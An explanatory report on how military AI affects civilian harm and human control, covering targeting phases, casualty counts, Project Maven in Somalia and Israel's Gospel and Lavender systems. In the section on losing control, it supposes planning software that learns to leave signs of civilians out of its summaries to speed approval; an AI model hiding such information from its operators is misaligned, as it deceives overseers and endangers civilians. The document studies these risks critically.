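# How military AI changes the destructiveness of war, and how people could lose control of autonomous weapons

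## What military AI does, and how destruction and control are measured

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, plan operations or advise commanders. Most of the newer software uses machine learning, meaning developers train it on examples instead of writing out every rule. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes two older systems that the United States fielded in the 1980s, the air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles steered themselves by comparing the ground below with stored terrain maps. Newer systems handle a much wider range of tasks. Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System all combine intelligence from many sources to help staff decide, among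 other things, what to attack.

Debates about military AI concern both destructiveness and control. Destructiveness means the deaths and physical damage that war causes. AI might reduce it by making attacks more accurate, or increase it by making attacks easier. The debate about control is over whether the people formally in charge of these systems can really direct and stop them. Treating "AI" as one thing quickly leads to mistakes in both debates, because software can be used at many different points in an attack.

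### From a possible target to a strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting handbook, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them". It divides the work into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing which weapons could do the job, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Other armed forces divide the work differently, and in practice the phases overlap and planners return to earlier ones.

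Military AI can help find and track a mobile missile launcher hidden near a town. Drones, satellites and radio intercepts each provide partial information, which software combines into one picture. An image classifier then marks a shape under some trees as a probable launcher, and a tracking program follows it when it moves. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists both jobs among those that AI-enabled tools now do or assist.

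Software can then rank the launcher against hundreds of other candidates and propose it to a commander on a list of targets. When the candidate is a person, the basis for proposing them is often statistical. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes tools that flag someone because data on their daily habits correlate with the habits of people already under suspicion, even if nobody has seen that person do anything hostile.

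To choose a weapon, planners have to decide how much destruction they want, which munition produces it, which aircraft can deliver that munition past the air defences, and which crews and refuelling tankers are free. The standard American cycle for planned air strikes allows 72 hours for this. Software can search the possible combinations much faster, and it can also estimate how many civilians a given bomb is likely to hurt. Blanchard and Bruun report that one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps users pick a munition.

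Once someone has approved the strike and the weapon is in the air, software may navigate it and then steer it through the last stretch of flight, called terminal guidance, with or without a radio link. Other software then helps analysts judge the damage, and their assessment helps determine the next target list. If the software wrongly shows the launcher as intact, a second strike will probably hit the same spot.

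The steps above apply to targets that planners knew about in advance. US doctrine has a separate process, dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during the current day's operations. Its steps are similar, but people have less time to check each one.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

The ranked list in the launcher example comes from a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after activation. An example is the close-in gun on a warship, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a command.

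Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the software is. An anti-personnel mine contains no AI, but it counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition because a footstep sets it off. A missile that steers itself towards a launcher an officer picked out is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced its guidance. It would be if it were sent to search a valley for anything that looks like a launcher. The person who activates it then doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

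If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe it and act on it before the bus is attacked. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect.

Discussions of control usually ask where the person stands relative to the "loop" of selecting and attacking:

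- In the loop, a person must approve each attack.
- On the loop, the system can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it.
- Out of the loop, no person can do either.

A single weapon system can move between these positions. In Patriot's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, so the operator is in the loop. In its auto-fire mode, it engages without that decision, which puts a supervising operator on the loop at best. A buried mine has nobody on the loop. According to the ICRC, people supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and armed forces mostly use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening.

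Governments' policy language is less precise than the three positions. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement" and France for "appropriate control" by a commander, according to AFP's report in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). A French admiral told AFP that the scope of such control varies with the system and the situation. A country can therefore keep its promise of human control while putting the person in quite different positions.

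### Three duties in the law of war

Whoever plans or launches an attack has to meet three legal duties, with or without AI. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps before and during the attack to verify the target and limit civilian harm.

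In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. It also accepted that well-designed decision-support tools, properly used, may help reduce civilian harm. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC concludes that because nobody intervenes after activation, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is manageable for a gun defending a ship on the open sea, but very hard in a town, where a lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon.

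### A formula for civilian deaths

Claims that AI makes war "more precise" and claims that it makes war "deadlier" can both be true, because they often concern different quantities. A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart:

expected civilian deaths = chance of war × strikes in the war × harm per strike

Harm per strike is the average number of civilians killed or injured in one attack, though here it counts only deaths. This formula helps identify which factor an argument is about, but it predicts nothing by itself, and no armed force is known to use it.

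Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of war over some period, would carry out 1,000 strikes in that war, and would kill one civilian for every two strikes. The expected toll is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 civilian deaths. If AI halves civilian deaths per strike to 0.25 but lets the country carry out ten times as many strikes, the expected toll rises fivefold, to 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.25 = 250.

A tenfold rise is plausible. Emily Tripp, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said the United States hit 13,000 targets in 40 days in Iran in 2026, about ten times as many as in its Yemen campaign the year before (Responsible Statecraft, *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*, 2026). But these were different wars, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

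Faster targeting can also leave the toll unchanged or lower it. The number of strikes covers the whole war, so hitting ten times as many targets a day adds no strikes if the war lasts a tenth as long. If the faster force deterred its enemy, cutting the chance of war from 10% to 2%, the toll in the example would drop back to 50.

The formula leaves out dead combatants, who can be the majority of those killed. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *United Kingdom, United States of America* puts the dead of the 2025 Yemen campaign at nearly 800, most of them probably fighters. The formula also leaves out damage to homes, farms, ports and power supplies, which can ruin lives long after the bombing stops.

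Rare catastrophes are a worse problem because averages from ordinary campaigns don't reflect them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills ten million people adds 10,000 expected deaths, which would far outweigh everything in the example above.

The factors also depend on one another. If leaders find strikes cheap and safe, they may go to war more readily, and a force that runs out of well-checked targets may move on to badly checked ones. Multiplying the factors' separate averages then gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose two wars are equally likely, one with 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.1 civilians each and one with 10,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 each. The true average toll is 2,505 civilian deaths. Multiplying the average number of strikes (5,050) by the average of the two harm rates (0.3) gives 1,515, which is about 40% too low.

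A low total also doesn't make any particular attack lawful. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that assessing proportionality requires contextual, qualitative judgement, and that heavy reliance on computed estimates may displace it. The same objection applies to using this formula to approve a strike.

### Why the dead are hard to count

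Even the simplest measure, the number of civilians killed, is uncertain. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that US operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025 (Department of War, *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties*, 2026). All the reported casualties came from three strikes in Yemen during Operation Rough Rider, an air campaign against the Houthi movement from 15 March to 6 May 2025.

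Most of the independent counts for that campaign are higher. The Yemen Data Project, which has logged air raids in the country since 2015, found at least 238 civilians killed. The Yemeni human rights organisation Mwatana found 208, in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), a Costs of War paper published by Brown University. But ACLED, a large conflict database, recorded only 131, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*, so official figures are not always the lowest.

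Part of the gap comes from differences in evidence. The Pentagon counts a case when it judges civilian casualties "more likely than not", using intelligence and planning records that outsiders never see. Its investigators visited none of the three Yemen sites and interviewed no witnesses there, because the area was contested. Mwatana's staff visited several sites and held 59 interviews. Timing also contributes to the gap, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other Yemen incidents and can revise a year's toll long afterward. The same document adds eight civilian deaths from a raid in Iraq in January 2018, eight years after the raid.

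Counts of civilian deaths also depend on who is considered a civilian. The Pentagon counted no civilian deaths from its 2025 attacks on boats that it accused of drug trafficking. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that those attacks killed over 100 civilians. Better sensors would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the legal status of the people on board.

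Casualty counts can also contain simple mistakes. For a strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the Department of War's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the numbers. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, which is probably right because the Uppsala researchers also put the dead there at over 60. Using the text's figure would lower the total to 132.

All this affects estimates of harm per strike. The Yemen Data Project counts 238 deaths and 339 US strikes, or 0.70 deaths per strike. ACLED counts 131 deaths and 461 strikes, or 0.28. Tripp's comparison with Iran implies roughly 1,300 targets in Yemen, which gives 0.18 deaths per target if we use the Yemen Data Project's death count. Switching databases or units could therefore make harm per strike appear to fall by more than half. The average also doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. In the Pentagon's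 table, two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths.

### Three ways of losing control

Control has no casualty table, but the failures do come in recognisably different kinds.

Nominal control is the least visible. A person formally approves the attack but lacks the time or information to judge it. For example, an officer who gets a few seconds and a confidence score, but not the images behind the score, has only nominal control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. In the Gulf News piece, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of giving the machine's recommendations "a rubber stamp".

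In an operational loss of control, a weapon does something its operators did not intend and cannot stop in time. For example, a ship's gun might fire at a friendly aircraft whose speed and course resemble a missile's before anyone can switch the gun off. The ICRC lists possible causes including hacking, false signals from an enemy and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems. The software needn't have any aim of its own, since even a badly placed mine can do harm that its operators did not intend and cannot stop in time.

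A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims or uses methods its operators do not want. Suppose developers train planning software to maximise the number of targets destroyed, and it learns to leave signs of civilians out of its summaries because those signs slow approval. The software is misaligned even though its sensors work and it has identified everything correctly, because it hides information from the people who use it. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) raise the related possibility that complex battle-management systems that set goals and plan for themselves might behave in unexpected ways that corrupt those goals, leading to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

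The categories can overlap in one attack, since an officer with a few seconds to decide is also least likely to notice that the planning software has left something out. But they need different remedies, because more time and better information help with nominal control but wouldn't help anyone control a gun that fires faster than people can react.

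## How better identification could reduce civilian deaths in each strike

The argument that military AI could spare civilians rests mainly on harm per strike, one factor in the formula above. If software helps people identify who is at the target, each strike should kill fewer civilians. How much it could help depends on why strikes kill civilians now.

### Why strikes kill civilians

Larry Lewis has studied that question for more than a decade at CNA, the research organisation that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses. CNA's work on it grew out of research on friendly fire. While reconstructing an incident from the Iraq war, its analysts found that a pilot had matched a threat report to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly troops there. They then applied the same method, which combines investigation reports, digital records from combat systems and press coverage,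 to about 2,000 cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) uses those cases to identify where AI might help.

Their main finding is that in about half of the strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan, the attackers had mistaken the civilians for fighters and aimed at them. The US military had assumed that the victims were bystanders near a genuine target. Lewis and Ilachinski blame this assumption for the continued rise in incidents between 2006 and 2008, when the US and its allies were trying to reduce civilian harm.

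Some misidentifications happen because civilians look or behave like fighters. In one case, a helicopter crew suspected that two figures digging in a road often used by troops were planting a bomb. The crew had time to move and look from another angle, saw that the figures were children, and held fire. Other misidentifications happen when a correctly identified target is lost and confused with someone else. For example, a drone following a fighter's car can lose it for a moment and pick up a civilian's car instead, and nobody checks whether it is the same vehicle.

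When the target is genuine, attackers usually do not expect to kill bystanders. Families hide in buildings that planners believe are empty, or arrive after the planners have made their estimate. In recent US operations, one of the leading causes of harm was people wandering into the area in the last moments before a strike, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings. Other bystanders die because a weapon misses, its blast reaches further than planned, or it sets off explosives stored at the target.

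CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later sorted the cases into 12 pathways to civilian harm and argued that AI could at least partly address each pathway. It traced most incidents to poor knowledge of the civilian surroundings, which it called a "blind spot" for targeting. For example, US analysts treat a driver's visit to a suspected militant's house as evidence against the driver, but Lewis and Ilachinski found no equivalent process for identifying signs that the driver is a civilian.

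On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul attacked a car that they believed belonged to a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's office before the attack. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the error to confirmation bias, saying that the operators read ambiguous information as support for what they already believed. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) notes that the US Air Force's inspector general also partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video.

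### What software could do before and during an attack

The simplest precaution is to compare a proposed target with a list of places that nobody should hit. Palantir, the US company behind the Maven Smart System, has built a tool that searches a circle around the target for schools, hospitals and homes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Every search includes the US military's global No-Strike List. The user chooses the radius, any additional data and how often to repeat the check. Because the No-Strike List can be out of date, Palantir wants to add phone locations, aid groups' photographs and social media posts, which staff couldn't sort by hand fast enough in a modern campaign. The check would still fail if the data were bad, and Crootof thinks bad data probably led to the apparent US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

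Software can also monitor the area around a target while the crew concentrates on the target. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that foundation models, which are large AI models adaptable to many tasks, could fill gaps in human attention that would otherwise lead to civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest more specific uses. An image classifier could raise an alert when someone walks into the target area. Another program could compare the image used for the original casualty estimate with a new one and flag changes, such as two extra cars beside a house. A third could warn that the car on the screen no longer matches the one analysts first identified. Software could also detect a red cross or red crescent, which crews easily miss through infrared sensors because colours are hard to distinguish. Australian forces have already tried detecting these symbols with software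 in field experiments.

Estimates of blast damage could be much better. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, the estimates describe a single moment and rely on standard statistics about where people spend their time, even though war changes where people sleep and shelter. Nobody corrects the models against the results of real strikes. Machine learning is well suited to this, but it requires accurate records of whom past strikes killed, and the Yemen cases in the previous section show how poor those records can be. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could also model damage to power or water supplies more accurately by accounting for local terrain and building materials.

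A better estimate saves lives only if it changes what someone does. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, told the magazine about a night in Afghanistan in 2010 when he was escorting an army convoy in an F-16 and gunmen fired on the convoy from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on them. He and his wingman decided not to, because the bombs would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings and the gunfire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Software could make such a choice easier by estimating the harm from each weapon and showing which other forces are on their way. Lewis and Ilachinski thought in 2022 that searching for tactical alternatives was too open-ended for AI, but AI models can now handle much more open-ended planning.

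Even after launch, operators can sometimes steer a weapon away from people, but in the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski studied, they often noticed a passer-by too late. An automatic alert could give them extra seconds, and the software could also pause an attack before launch if it detected someone new. Lewis and Ilachinski think that in Kabul, an alert about people near the car, together with a record of civilian sites such as the aid office, might have made the crew look again.

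Each of these tools prevents a death only if several steps succeed. Suppose passers-by make up 20% of the civilians killed in strikes, an alert detects 70% of them, and crews can act on half of the alerts in time. Civilian deaths would then fall by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 7%. Errors can also build up when one program uses another's output, as the AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf warned in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If three programs in a row are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

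Lewis and Ilachinski matched AI methods to causes of harm by their own judgement, so their work shows where AI might help but not how much. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Afghanistan and didn't involve AI. After CNA's analysis in 2009, US and allied forces tightened their rules for air strikes and changed procedures at checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. This suggests armed forces can prevent many of these deaths once they understand the causes. But it is a before-and-after comparison in a changing war, so it can't prove the new rules caused the drop.

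David Deptula, a retired US general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes such tools but doubts they would matter in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. But a Defense Department official told the magazine that speed would raise the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming would send some weapons off course. If so, even modest precautions would be worth having. Some legal scholars, cited by Marguiles, argue that armed forces' duty of "constant care" toward civilians already includes trying to use new technology such as AI.

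### The precedent of precision bombs

People once had similar hopes for guided bombs. In the Second World War, an unguided bomb dropped from high altitude commonly missed by hundreds of metres. A modern laser- or satellite-guided bomb usually lands within a few metres of its aiming point.

American bombing kills far fewer civilians than it did in the Second World War. By the usual estimates, the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in one night. Airwars estimates that US strikes killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians in the two decades after the attacks of September 2001. The United States declared at least 91,340 strikes in that time, which gives roughly 0.25 to 0.53 civilian deaths per declared strike. Technology explains only part of the change, because the bombers over Tokyo set out to burn the city. But guided bombs made it practical to destroy one building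 and leave the rest of the street standing.

Guided bombs also changed which buildings commanders were willing to attack. A commander who would never approve an unguided bomb on a single flat in a crowded block might approve a guided one. Strikes on any given target can therefore do less harm while commanders choose more targets in places where more civilians live. AI checks could have the same effect. Deptula recalled that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Software that makes commanders more confident could shorten such waits, but this would protect civilians only if the confidence were justified.

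Accurate weapons also don't protect people whom the attacker has misidentified. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and also cites the Kabul strike. In both cases the weapons hit what the crews were aiming at. Attacking a correctly identified target can be just as deadly. One of the two Yemen attacks in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) hit a port, where even an accurate bomb kills the people working there.

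Unlike guided bombs, AI can help identify targets. If Lewis and Ilachinski are right that misidentification caused about half of the Afghan incidents, AI could address a large share of the harm that better aim did not reduce.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that developers trained the project's software on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage before it reached Baledogle, a base for US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. The Maven Smart System later grew out of the project.

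On 18 November 2026 Airwars published an analysis of what followed. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The Intercept ran the analysis the same day as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It relied on Airwars' database of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, which, as The Intercept (2020) described it, draws on official statements, news reports, social media posts and internal military documents. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the counts:

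| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher rate. Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

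The rise in deaths per strike is too uncertain to show that Maven made strikes more dangerous either. The last row of the table implies that about 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 or more of the later ones harmed civilians. If the real risk had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four.

The totals also depend on which reports Airwars counts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally of the campaign since 2007, put civilian deaths at 91 to 167 in cases with reasonably good sources, and at 244 to 407 across all allegations. US forces had acknowledged five. Shabibi's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the tally's lower figure of 91 for nearly 19 years, so Shabibi's analysis must use broader or newer data than that figure does. If it includes weaker reports, closer press attention after 2017 could account for some of the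 rise.

### Other explanations for the rise

US policy in Somalia changed in the same year as the software. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2019), this lifted Obama-era rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to review each attack. Shabibi also names these looser rules as a cause, along with approval at lower ranks and heavier use of private contractors.

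Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven. The dates don't separate the causes either, because the looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived and so cover more than a third of the "before" period.

Later years also suggest that policy strongly influenced the number of strikes. According to figures from Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, reported by Common Dreams, the United States carried out 63 airstrikes in Somalia in 2019 but 51 during all four years of Biden's presidency. In 2025, with Trump back in office, it carried out at least 96. The United States had Maven in service throughout, so its presence alone can't explain the fall and later rise.

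A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and it may not always know. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. US Central Command's chief technology officer had said publicly that Maven helped identify the targets of that night's raids. But when reporters asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI use, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

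The 2017 version of Maven is also weak evidence of what AI systems from 2026 can do. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from, but software that immature was unlikely to save many civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians. The Somalia data don't support that claim, but they are too weak to refute it.

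### The strike at Barisha

Shabibi's analysis also describes a single attack in which Maven's role is much clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after the three men finished work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

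Helicopters fired on the men, killing Barakat's friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

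Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not show the commander that the people inside were farm workers. Without the detection, the vehicle might well have passed unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase harm if it finds more possible threats without helping people rule them out. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed using the same kind of image recognition to protect civilians, by warning crews when people move into a target area so that the crews can wait.

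### What armed forces ask for

Lewis and Ilachinski anticipated the problem four years before the Somalia analysis. They found that armed forces around the world do not seek new equipment to protect civilians. Even guided bombs, which governments often present as humane, were bought to destroy targets more effectively. On this view, the Somalia results come from a program for finding targets faster, so they are weak evidence about software designed to warn people about civilians.

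More recent sources support this account of what armed forces want. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says current systems are mainly used to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Just Security describes an "acute civilian data deficit", in which armed forces have vast amounts of data about the enemy but very little about civilians. Palantir's site checks are one existing protective feature, but commanders decide how widely to search and which additional data to include.

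This argument covers only what AI could do. Civilians benefit only if an armed force buys the protective version, gives its staff time to use it and records the results. The United States took some steps in that direction in 2022, when a Pentagon action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. Crootof writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for the wider effort and later scrapped it. Air Force Times reported that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The following month, his deputy signed a memo pushing all the US military services to adopt Maven by September.

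## How faster target selection increases the number of strikes

Most of the additional civilian deaths in Airwars' Somalia comparison came from a rise in the number of strikes. Those figures can't show whether Maven caused the rise, but targeting software could cause one. An air force can run out of documented targets long before it runs out of bombs, so supplying targets faster lets it bomb more.

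### Why air forces run out of targets

Before an air force bombs a building, someone normally has to find out what is inside, write up the evidence and get approval. In December 2024 The Washington Post described how Israel did this for its "target bank", a list of places and people linked to Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until 2023, said that analysts used to add about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

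An air force can use up a list of targets within weeks. Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine that the air force hit 100 to 200 targets a day and had nothing of military value left to bomb after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021 (*'A mass assassination factory'*). Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, 8200, in 2021, had written a book in which he called human analysts a "bottleneck" and proposed machine learning as the solution.

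Suppose an air force has the aircraft and bombs to hit 400 targets a day, but its analysts document only 20, and the rules on civilian harm let commanders attack half of those. It carries out 10 strikes a day. Relaxing the rules completely would raise that to 20. Software that documented 1,000 targets a day would raise it to 400 under the same rules, because 500 targets would qualify and the air force could hit only 400 of them. But if the rules let commanders attack only one target in a hundred, 1,000 documented targets would lead to 10 strikes. So the software increases the number of strikes only if commanders want to strike more and the rules let them.

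### What the Gospel and Lavender do

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly proposes places. According to The Washington Post, it combines hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, social media and signals from underground seismic sensors. It produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and +972's sources say it also recommends the homes of suspected fighters as targets. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said this cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Kochavi said that in the war of May 2021 the system produced 100 new targets a day, twice as many as analysts had once produced in a year.

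Lavender proposes people as targets. The main account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers trained the software on data about known members, and it searches for other people with similar features. Sariel's book lists features that such a system could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

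In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be bombed at home, however junior. Analysts could not identify tens of thousands of junior members by hand. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists.

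At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a flagged person came home, and the air force often bombed the house with the family inside. It used cheaper unguided bombs for junior members. Two officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. The army several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a senior commander.

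The officers also described counting more people as targets to keep up the number of strikes. On days when too few people scored above the threshold, officers lowered it because superiors were shouting at them to bring more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### What a lower threshold does

If 10% of the 37,000 people were flagged by mistake, that would be 3,700 people. But the 90% accuracy figure came from one sample at one time, and the error rate can rise steeply when officers lower the threshold, because few people in Gaza are fighters. According to +972, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members there, or 1.3% of the population, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of everyone else produces many mistakes.

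Suppose a strict threshold flags 60% of the 30,000 members and 0.1% of the other 2.27 million people, while a looser one flags 80% of members and 1% of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical because Israel has not published Lavender's actual rates.

| | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 18,000 | 2,270 | 11% |
| Looser threshold | 24,000 | 22,700 | 49% |
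| Added by loosening | 6,000 | 20,430 | 77% |

More than three-quarters of the people the looser threshold adds are not members, even though it still correctly leaves out 99% of non-members. Confirming that each target is male would remove only the women from the list, and the non-members whose habits most resemble fighters' are probably mostly men.

The definition of a "member" can change too. The officer who described lowering the threshold said that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained it said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Software trained on such data learns to treat some civilians' habits as signs of militancy. A correct score can also lead to a strike on the wrong person, because Lavender's output is tied to phones,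 and Gazans often gave their phones to relatives or lost them during the war.

### The Israeli military's denials and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts independently verify every target, commanders weigh military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and most of its munitions are precision-guided.

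The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of the AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200 described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that his staff set. He added that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the competing accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

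It is less clear how carefully people checked those targets. The Post's sources said a review could take from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But they also said that the IDF cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one when the war began, and that some soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

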